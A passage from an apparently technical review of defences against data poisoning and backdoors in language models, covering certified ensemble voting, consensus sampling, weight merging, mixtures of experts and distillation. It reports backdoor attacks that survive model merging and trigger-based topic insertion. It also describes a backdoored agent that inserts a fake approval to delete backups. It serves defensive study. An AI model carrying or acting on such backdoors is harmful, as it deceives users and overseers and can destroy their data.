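With batches of 100 prompts, this raised first-token validity at k = 9 from 26–55% to 93–99%, and the horizon rose to 21–23 tokens. However, the guarantee covers a number of answers without identifying which ones, so it offers little protection against an attacker who cares about only one of the 100 prompts, as someone planting a backdoor might.

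The vote also worked well against the topic-insertion attack described earlier, which used "What do you think?" as its trigger. In the full set of tests, which covered three base models, four topics and two temperatures, the attack's success rate on a single model ranged from 1.3% to 48.9%. The vote lowered it in every case, to 5.7% at most.

### The shared model behind the votes

All these certificates assume that the shared pretrained model is clean, and that model probably explains much of the agreement among the copies. Without fine-tuning, the 500 copies in the tool-use ensemble would be identical, so with a fixed decoding rule they would agree on every prompt and get the largest possible radius, at an accuracy of 40%. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy to 67%, and the copies still agreed in the median case, so they must have learned much the same thing from different examples. That is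 easier when they only have to adjust skills they already share. By comparison, the 250 image classifiers that Levine and Feizi trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 had a median radius of only 5, out of a possible 124.

The copies with 13 frozen layers complicate this explanation, because they had even more in common yet agreed less. Perhaps three trainable layers were not enough to learn the task from 100 examples, and each copy made different mistakes. A direct test would compare copies of one pretrained model with models pretrained on separate data, using the same fine-tuning shards for both. Ghitu and Wicker didn't run one, so their radius of 249 is weak evidence of what separately pretrained experts would achieve.

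Models can also agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a panel of four models from different families. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, which are harder tests. The paper attributes this limit to errors the models share. Experts trained on different parts of the same web crawl would probably share at least as many errors.

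No published certificate seems to cover the pretraining of a language model. Later work in 2026 extended the method to inferred programs, and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, also from 2026, extended it with a closer analysis of classifiers. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* uses a single-model approach and covers energy-use data, medical images and driving data.

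Differential privacy can limit the influence of training data without voting, but the limit weakens quickly as the number of poisoned documents grows. If one document can change a probability by a factor of e, then 250 documents can change it by a factor of up to e²⁵⁰, so the limit offers no protection.

### Consensus sampling

Voting fails on long texts partly because it requires the models to choose the same words. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a weaker requirement, in which the system returns one model's answer if enough of the others could plausibly have written it.

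Suppose there are M models, and the developer believes that at least s of them are safe but doesn't know which ones. The system makes up to R attempts.

1. Pick a model at random and let it write a complete answer y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the M models gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers, divided by the average of all M.
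4. If no attempt succeeds, abstain, which means giving no answer.

The table applies this to the question about the daily dose of a painkiller, with three models and s = 2. An attacker has poisoned model C. To keep the example small, there are only three possible answers.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average of two lowest | Average of all | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
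| "4 grams a day" | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.383 | 72% |
| "Up to 4 g daily" | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.050 | 0.225 | 0.316 | 71% |
| "40 grams a day" | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.301 | 0.3% |

The system draws the dangerous answer about 30% of the time but almost always rejects it, so it returns that answer in 0.1% of single attempts. It accepts the two correct answers about equally often, although their wording differs. With five attempts, it returns the dangerous answer about 0.2% of the time and abstains about 3% of the time.

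Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The chance that one attempt returns y is the chance of drawing it, which is the average of all M models' probabilities, multiplied by the chance of accepting it. The average of all M cancels, leaving the average of the s lowest probabilities. This is at most the average over any s models, including the s safest, and making up to R attempts multiplies the risk by at most R. In the example, the bound is 5 × 0.1% = 0.5%. The proof works for any set of unsafe answers, so nobody has to define which answers are unsafe.

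Another way to see the guarantee is to imagine R answers drawn from the safe models alone. The other models can only influence which of these the system returns or make it abstain. The bound applies to each prompt separately, so the risk adds up with repeated prompts.

This is a weaker guarantee than a vote gives, because the answer may differ from the one clean training would have given. It is stronger in another way, because a vote can fail once half of the models are poisoned, whereas with s = 1 the bound holds if a single model is safe. The attacker can then stop the system from answering, but cannot make it answer dangerously more than R times as often as the safe model would.

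### The price in abstention

The system abstains less often when the models' probabilities overlap more. Let Z be the sum, over all possible answers, of the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to each answer. Each attempt succeeds with probability Z, and the system abstains if all R attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R. In the painkiller example, Z is about 0.5. Allowing more attempts reduces abstention but raises the bound on risk proportionally.

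Small differences in style can make the overlap tiny. Suppose two safe models write the same content, but at certain points one uses a particular wording 90% of the time and the other uses it 10% of the time. If the choices are independent and s = 1, Z is 20% with one such point, 5.6% with three and 0.2% with nine. Kalai and colleagues point out that this calculation is too pessimistic for models that adapt to the text so far, since a model may keep to a convention once it has started using it. But they accept that overlap can shrink exponentially with length, and suggest the method mainly for short or tightly specified answers.

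The main experiment avoided the problem by using two identical safe sources. All the sources used the same image-generating model, but an unsafe one hid a credit card number in its images. Over 30 prompts, the system never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt and on none with four. The formula predicts abstention rates of 50% and 6% for two identical safe sources, so the results fit the theory, but they don't show how different models would fare.

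Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tested the method on six separately fine-tuned copies of a language model, five trained on harmful medical advice and one on sound advice. With s = 1 and up to 20 attempts, consensus sampling answered 89 of 320 medical questions, and two of those answers were harmful. A single model trained on all the data answered every question and gave 28 harmful answers.

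In another test, only one of four models had learned harmful advice. Consensus sampling answered 2 of 80 questions with s = 1 and 78 with s = 3, and one of those 78 answers was harmful. The method can therefore be useful when the developer has good reason to believe that most of the models are safe.

Narang and colleagues avoid abstaining by combining the models at every token. One of their rules takes the lowest probability that any model gives each possible token, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. In the test with six models, this rule answered every question and gave 22 harmful answers. A variant that falls back on the original model when the others disagree gave five. But neither rule has the guarantee of consensus sampling, because rescaling can greatly raise a token's lowest probability, from 0.05 to 0.38 in one of their worked examples.

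One objection to certificates such as Ghitu and Wicker's is that they count poisoned examples, which doesn't help if a hostile supplier corrupts everything it provides. A vote that counts poisoned suppliers instead would meet this objection, but it would need many suppliers.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a different way to stop the system from abstaining. When every attempt fails, its Reliable Consensus Sampling algorithm keeps up to s of the rejected answers, starting with those that were most likely to be accepted. It then returns the one with the largest total support from the M − s models that favour it most.

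The attacker may control exactly those models. In the painkiller example, suppose the system makes two attempts, "4 grams a day" and "40 grams a day", and rejects both. With s = 2, it keeps both and returns the one with the higher probability, which is "40 grams a day" (0.9, against 0.6 for "4 grams a day").

Their bound on risk has two parts. The first is R times the average risk of the safe models, as before. The second is the chance that all the attempts fail, multiplied by the risk of the final choice. Cui and colleagues treat the second part as negligible because it shrinks exponentially with R. But in their own simulations, the original method abstained 71.8% of the time when the unsafe models were in a minority. If the new method fails as often, most answers come from the final choice, and the bound is almost useless.

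They report that the share of responses from safe models rose from 20.4% to 82.9%. This measure counts an abstention as a failure, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as safe. Subtracting the safe responses and the abstentions from the total shows that the share of responses from unsafe models also rose, from 7.8% to 17.1%, or from 15.6% to 32.1% when the unsafe models colluded. The new method answers far more often, but it also about doubles the share of responses from unsafe models.

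### What separate training data would add

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not justify the assumption that s models are safe. Training the models on disjoint data would partly justify it. If each document can reach only one model, k poisoned documents leave at least M − k models exactly as clean training would have made them. The developer can then set s = M − k, and the risk is at most R times the average risk of those clean models. Vyas and colleagues used such a split in a 2023 predecessor of the method, so that a copyrighted work could influence only one model.

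An attacker can still try to force abstention by making the poisoned models give every sensible answer a probability of zero. The formula for Z shows how well this works. The table assumes 501 models and, as a best case, that the clean models assign identical probabilities.

| Poisoned documents covered | Clean models (s) | Chance of an answer per attempt | Attempts needed to answer 95% of the time |
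|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 401 | 75% | 3 |
| 200 | 301 | 34% | 8 |
| 250 | 251 | 0.4% | about 750 |

Covering 100 poisoned documents raises the bound on risk only a little, but near the limit of 250 the bound rises to about 750 times a clean model's risk. This might still be acceptable for a backdoor, because a clean model would hardly ever produce the attacker's output by chance, but not for mistakes that clean models make one time in a thousand.

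A developer who cares only about safety could use 251 models with s = 1. At least one would be clean after 250 poisoned documents, and each could train on twice as much text as with 501 models. But a single poisoned document could then stop the system from answering, and even without an attack it could answer only when the same text was plausible under all 251 models.

Consensus sampling relies on overlap between models much as a vote relies on redundancy. Experts trained on different domains would have little of either. A legal expert assigns a very low probability to a good answer about chemotherapy, much like a clean model does to a poisoned answer, and the acceptance rule cannot distinguish the two cases.

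## Merging the experts into one model

Voting requires running every expert on every token, so nine experts use nine times the compute of one. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Branch-Train-MiX*, that keeping experts separate leaves the developer without a single network to post-train. Most developers therefore merge the experts by averaging their weights, combining them into a mixture of experts, or training a new model on the ensemble's answers (distillation). Of these methods, only distillation can preserve a certificate, and only under strict conditions.

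### Averaging the weights

Experts copied from one seed model have the same layout, so a developer can average them parameter by parameter. The averaged model takes no more computation to run than one expert. Li and colleagues tried this with their eight domain experts. The table gives perplexity on the eight training domains.

| How the experts are combined | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
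|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the weights | 47.4 | 18.0 |
| Likeliest single expert for each domain | 18.0 | 13.8 |
| Weighted average of the weights | 18.0 | 13.4 |
| Full ensemble | 17.2 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary model, for comparison | 19.9 | 14.2 |

The plain average is much worse than an ordinary model. At the larger size, the weighted average keeps two thirds of the ensemble's advantage. But Li and colleagues computed separate weights for each target domain, so the 13.4 comes from a different merged model for each domain, not a single model for all of them. They also based the weights on the experts' predictions, so an attacker who poisons an expert can manipulate the weights.

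Averaging works best when the seed phase takes about 60–70% of the computation, but a longer seed phase means that more of the training data is not covered by any certificate.

Neither kind of average has a certificate of its own. Suppose eight of nine experts have the value 2 for some parameter, and an attacker who controls the ninth wants a plain average of 5. The attacker sets the ninth expert's value to 9 × 5 − 8 × 2 = 29. The same calculation works for any target and every parameter, so an attacker who controls one expert can turn the average into any network. Someone who can only plant documents has far less control, but a certificate requires a proven limit on how far one document can move the parameters, and nobody seems to have proved a useful one for a large language model.

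Statisticians limit the effect of extreme values by taking the median or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. With nine experts, the median of each parameter stays within the range of the clean experts' values as long as the attacker controls no more than four. However, the merged network's output can still fall outside the range of the clean experts' outputs. An example is a toy network with two parameters, a and b, whose output is a × b.

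| Model | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clean expert | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second clean expert | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Poisoned expert | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Median of each parameter | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both medians lie within the clean range of 0 to 2, yet the merged output is 4, which neither clean expert would give. If the third expert had been clean, with both parameters at 0, the merged output would have been 0. A language model passes its input through billions of parameters in dozens of layers, which gives an attacker far more ways to manipulate the output. The median can also discard what makes an expert useful. If a parameter changed much only in the math expert, the merged model loses that change.

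### Whether backdoors survive averaging

In practice, averaging still helps against ordinary backdoors. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tuned five small language models to judge film reviews, each on data poisoned with a different backdoor. The backdoors worked 95% of the time on average. After the team averaged the five models with a clean one, the backdoors worked 23.1% of the time. A clean model gives the attacker's answer on 18.4% of the same inputs by mistake, so little of the poisoning remained. Averaging one backdoored model with one clean model helped less, leaving success rates between 35% and 66%.

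Each backdoor in the six-model average came from only one model. Averaging would presumably dilute a backdoor less if an attacker poisoned several shards with the same trigger.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, saw the same dilution in image classifiers, where earlier backdoors succeeded less than 20% of the time after merging. They then designed an attack for merged models that needed only one contributed model and had a success rate above 90%. The backdoor could also affect tasks that honest contributors had supplied. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, also found that backdoors spread to clean tasks. Their defence lowered the success rate by only 2 to 10 percentage points and reduced accuracy by about 1%.

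Later defences have done better. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, found that clean models can weaken a backdoor in a merge, but that backdoors exploiting weaknesses already in the shared pretrained model tend to persist. They proposed that the defender plant a simple backdoor, measure how it changes the parameters, and subtract that change from the merged model. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, retested this defence against BadMerging and compared it with a new one, which trains an extra model to resist backdoors and merges it in. They used six image classifiers, one of them backdoored. The last column shows results for an attacker who knows how the new defence works.

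| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success | Success of the informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 98.4% | 99.96% |
| Subtraction | 42.9% | 64.2% | 80.1% |
| New defence | 58.7% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

The new defence is impressive, but it has no certificate, and Zhu and colleagues designed the informed attacker themselves. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* that a language model can pass backdoor checks on its own and still give a merged model a backdoor, even when the attacker doesn't know which other models or which merging method the developer will use.

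These findings conflict less than they seem. In the attacks that survive merging, the attacker trains a whole model and hands it over, as a dishonest data owner could do with FlexOlmo. Someone who plants web pages has much less control. The experiments by Arora and colleagues are closer to the web-page case, though they poisoned a fifth of the training examples, far more than anyone could poison in a pretraining corpus. Averaging probably weakens most backdoors when a developer trains every expert in-house.

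### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts keeps the experts' feed-forward networks separate and merges the rest. Sukhbaatar and colleagues built one with a method they call BTX. They trained three copies of Llama-2 7B, an open language model, on mathematics, code and Wikipedia respectively, and kept the original as a fourth expert. They used the four feed-forward networks in each layer as the mixture's experts, averaged the attention layers and all other parameters, and then trained the whole model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

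BTX had an average benchmark score of 47.9. A single ordinary model trained on the same data scored 44.5, and the separate experts, used two at a time in the style of branch-train-merge, scored 43.4. The separate experts were not trained on the last 80 billion tokens, and the lack of that training may explain part of their lower score.

This joint training ends isolation, because any document used in it can influence the whole network. In a shorter run, freezing the feed-forward experts during this stage made almost no difference to the scores, which suggests that the stage mainly tunes the router and the averaged attention layers. A developer could therefore keep the feed-forward networks isolated with little loss in performance. But the attention layers and the router, which process every token, would still be trained on everyone's data.

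FlexOlmo avoids joint training on private data. Shi and colleagues compared it with other ways of combining experts, using four datasets: public text, mathematics, educational text and code. They averaged each method's scores over 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Plain average of the weights | 39.6 |
| BTX, with joint training on public data only | 40.0 |
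| Weighted average of the weights | 42.2 |
| Math expert alone | 42.5 |
| Branch-train-merge ensemble | 43.4 |
| Jointly trained mixture, equal computation | 46.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Jointly trained mixture, equal data | 51.5 |

(The two scores of 43.4 for branch-train-merge are a coincidence, since the two studies used different benchmarks.)

BTX outperformed the ensemble in the original BTX paper but scored lower than it here. Shi and colleagues point out that public data alone are a poor substitute for the joint training BTX was designed for. The 40.0 result is therefore not a fair measure of BTX as designed, though it does fairly measure how well BTX works when the owners won't share their data.

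How separate training compares with joint training depends on whether the models are matched on computation or on data. A jointly trained model given the same computation as FlexOlmo used only half as much data and did slightly worse. When joint training used the same data, it took twice the computation and scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo. FlexOlmo's lead over the branch-train-merge ensemble comes largely from mathematics, where FlexOlmo scored 50.7 and the ensemble scored 21.2.

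### BAR and the shared layers

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, April 2026) extended this kind of design to post-training. Its method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), has three stages.

1. Train each expert separately, alongside a frozen expert that preserves the original model's abilities. The math and code experts go through mid-training (further pretraining on text from their domain), fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that software can check. The tool-use and safety experts need only the fine-tuning.
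2. Assemble the experts into one mixture, and average any shared layers that have come to differ.
3. Train the router on a 5% sample of the fine-tuning data from all the domains.

With 7-billion-parameter models, BAR scored 49.1 across seven benchmark categories. Retraining one model on all the data, including mid-training, scored 50.5, and BTX scored 46.7. Plain weight averaging scored 36.9 without mid-training but only 6.5 after it. Morrison and colleagues suspect that mid-training moves the experts too far apart to average.

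BAR gives up the isolation that FlexOlmo's frozen layers provide. Morrison and colleagues found that experts could not learn some skills with the shared layers frozen. The tool-use expert, which has to learn new special tokens, scored 20.3 on tool use with the token embeddings and output layer frozen and 46.4 when they could change. So the team let these parts change during fine-tuning, and all the shared layers change during reinforcement learning. Merging averages the shared layers, so a document that poisoned the code expert's attention layers also affects answers about medicine.

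The benchmarks give little sign of this. When the team replaced the code expert with a better one, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9 and no other category's score changed by more than 2 points. This supports upgrading a model in parts. But a backdoor changes the answers to a few prompts that no benchmark contains, so steady averages can't show that the code data have no effect elsewhere.

### Why experts inside one network cast no votes

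A mixture of experts would have no separate votes to count, even if its experts were perfectly isolated and its router were fixed. Suppose a layer gives three experts equal weight. Two clean experts output 1 and a poisoned one outputs 100, so the layer passes on 34 instead of 1. The two clean experts in the next layer take 34 as input, so their outputs change even though their parameters are exactly what clean training would have produced. FlexOlmo has 32 layers, and by the last one every expert may be working from corrupted numbers. The network then produces a single set of probabilities for the next token, so the choice of token can't be traced to any one expert.

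A developer could still use FlexOlmo for voting by splitting it into smaller models. Each owner's expert was trained in a small mixture with the public expert, and each such mixture is a complete language model. If the public model is clean, a vote among seven of these mixtures could have a certified radius of up to 3 dishonest owners. This requires seven model runs per token and loses much of the combined model's gains, since only one of the seven is good at mathematics.

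A developer could also merge nine experts into three mixtures, each with its own router and joint training, and have the mixtures vote. One poisoned document would reach only one mixture, so a unanimous answer would have a radius of 1. But three ordinary models trained on three larger shards would have the same radius, so grouping is worthwhile only if the developer wants separate experts for another reason, such as letting data owners withdraw their data.

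### Distilling the vote

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of other models, called teachers. Here the teachers would be the experts, and the student would train on prompts labeled with the answers that win the experts' vote. The student takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size, and a certificate carries over to it under three conditions.

1. The developer fixes the list of prompts without using any data the attacker can reach.
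2. Every label has a radius of at least k.
3. The student starts from trusted parameters, and its training is reproducible, so identical examples produce an identical model.

If the attacker changes at most k documents, no label changes. The student then trains on the same examples from the same starting point, so the resulting model and its answer to any prompt are also the same. Every answer the student gives therefore has a radius of at least k.

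Unlike the original vote, the student's certificate also covers prompts on which the teachers would have split and prompts containing a trigger, because the attacker's documents can affect the student only through the labels. Harmless-looking outputs, such as lists of numbers, can pass a behaviour from teacher to student, but certified labels cannot pass on the effects of the poison in this way, because clean teachers would have written the same labels. The certificate does not guarantee that the student's answers are correct.

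The labels have to be discrete choices rather than the teachers' averaged probabilities, because one poisoned teacher can shift an average slightly on every prompt. Distillation often uses the averages because they contain more information.

Computation is not the main obstacle. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. A student with 1 billion parameters needs about 20 billion tokens of text, and 501 teachers of the same size could write them with

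2 × 10⁹ × 501 × 2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²² operations,

a third of what training the teachers took. The difficulty is that a radius of 250 requires all 501 teachers to agree on every one of those 20 billion tokens. A developer would more realistically start from a trusted pretrained model and distil a narrow skill with short answers, such as choosing a tool. That brings back the problem of finding a pretrained model to trust.

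### Labels that are too close to call

The student's radius is only as large as the smallest radius among its labels. If each label independently has a 99.9% chance of reaching radius k, the chance that all 10,000 labels reach it is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

Discarding the labels that fall short can break the proof. Suppose there are nine teachers and the developer keeps only labels with a radius of at least 2, which requires a lead of at least 5 votes. A 7–2 vote qualifies, but one poisoned document can make it 6–3, and the developer then discards the prompt. The winning answer is the same, but the student now trains on a different set of examples, so any of its answers might change. Removing the failures by hand causes the same problem.

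To discard labels safely, the developer must also prove that poisoning would not change which labels are discarded. Suppose the rule keeps a prompt if its lead is at least t. Since k documents can change a lead by up to 2k votes, a prompt is certain to be kept if its lead is at least t + 2k, and certain to be discarded if its lead is below t − 2k. No prompt may fall in between. With 501 teachers, k = 50 and t = 251, every lead would have to be at most 150 or at least 351. Among thousands of prompts, some will almost certainly have leads between those values.

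It may be better to keep every prompt and count the weak labels, meaning those with a radius below k. If there are three, the attacker can change at most those three. The developer can use a hash function to divide the prompts among seven students and let the students vote. Three changed labels can corrupt at most three students, so any answer on which all seven agree still has a radius of at least k. This follows from the same arithmetic as the original vote, and serving seven students takes much less compute than serving 501 teachers. Only an experiment could show whether weak labels are ever that rare.

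### How well a student copies its teachers

Narang and colleagues found that a student model can learn almost all of an ensemble's behaviour. They tuned one teacher on each data source and combined the teachers' probabilities at every token to write new answers to the sources' prompts. They then trained the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on those answers.

In one test, two teachers had learned to end every reply with a joke, which stood for a useful skill. Each had also learned to begin replies with its own label, "Eagle" or "Topaz", which stood for an unwanted behavior. The student ended 301 of 320 replies with a joke and never used either label. Running both teachers together gave almost the same result, with 305 jokes and no labels.

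Another test used four teachers that had all learned to classify users' requests. One to three of them had also trained on bad medical advice. The students classified 86.4–87.5% of requests correctly, compared with 65.8% for the original model, and gave bad medical advice in 2.5–5.0% of their replies to medical questions. Averaging the teachers' weight changes also preserved the useful skill but kept more of the bad advice.

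Requiring all the teachers to agree can remove useful skills. When only three of four teachers had learned to add the joke, requiring support from all four produced no jokes in 128 replies. Requiring support from three produced 104, and the student trained on those answers produced 115. But the same three-teacher threshold let through more bad medical advice as more teachers learned it: 1 bad reply in 80 with one such teacher, 13 with two and 36 with three.

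None of this provides a certificate. The prompts came from the same sources as the answers, so a hostile source could add prompts of its own. Any teacher can also influence the text, if only slightly, through the combined probabilities. Narang and colleagues add that one actor could pose as several sources, and that they did not test sources that adapt to the rule. In the medical test, teachers with the same role had trained on the same data with different random seeds, so they agreed more readily than independent sources would.

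### What it costs to serve the vote

If a developer can't distil the vote, they have to keep running all the experts. With S experts of N parameters each, every token takes about 2 × S × N operations. In the even split of 10 trillion tokens, the experts have 500 billion parameters in total, whether there are nine of them or 501. Adding shards therefore doesn't increase the compute needed for serving, but it makes the answers worse.

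A vote among 501 small experts takes 501 times as much computation as running one of them, and about 23 times as much as running the 22-billion-parameter model that a developer could have trained instead on the same training budget. At 2 bytes per parameter, the experts take up about a terabyte of memory, which requires 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each.

Response time is less of a problem. Ghitu and Wicker's 150 seconds came from running 500 copies in turn on one processor. In parallel, each token takes as long as the slowest expert, plus the time to collect votes of a few bytes each. If each expert has a 1% chance of a delay on any token, at least one of nine is late 9% of the time, and at least one of 501 more than 99% of the time. But the system can move on once 251 of the 501 experts have chosen the same token, because the remaining votes can't change the winner and are needed only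 to calculate the radius.

A merged model can speed up the vote without weakening the certificate. In speculative decoding, a fast model drafts several tokens and a slower one checks them in a single pass. The merged model would write the draft, and each expert would compute its votes for every position in the draft at once. The system keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from the winner of the vote, and replaces that token with the winner. The output is exactly what voting on one token at a time would produce, so a backdoor in the merged model could slow the system down but could not change the text. The experts do at least as much computation as before, so the speedup does not lower the cost of running them.

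The developer can save money by reserving the vote for outputs that could do serious harm, such as an agent's commands. Suppose a merged model the size of one expert handles every request, and 501 experts also vote on 1% of them. The average cost is 1 + 0.01 × 501, or about six times that of the merged model alone. If the experts vote on only 0.1% of requests, it is about 1.5 times. The saving depends much more on how many requests go to a vote than on how many tokens the experts write, because each expert has to read the whole prompt before it can vote on a single command.

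The merged model must not decide which requests need a vote, since a backdoor could make it skip the vote on dangerous ones. A fixed rule is safer, such as requiring a vote on every command that deletes files or sends money. The experts also shouldn't read anything the merged model has written, apart from the proposed command. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and a backdoor makes the merged model add a note that the user has approved deleting all backups. Clean experts that read the note may vote unanimously to delete them. The certificate for that vote would be valid, but it applies only if the prompt is the same with and without poisoning, and here the backdoor changed the prompt. If the experts see only the user's request and one proposed tool from a fixed list, the developer can certify the vote on every tool in advance, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which tool the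 merged model proposes.
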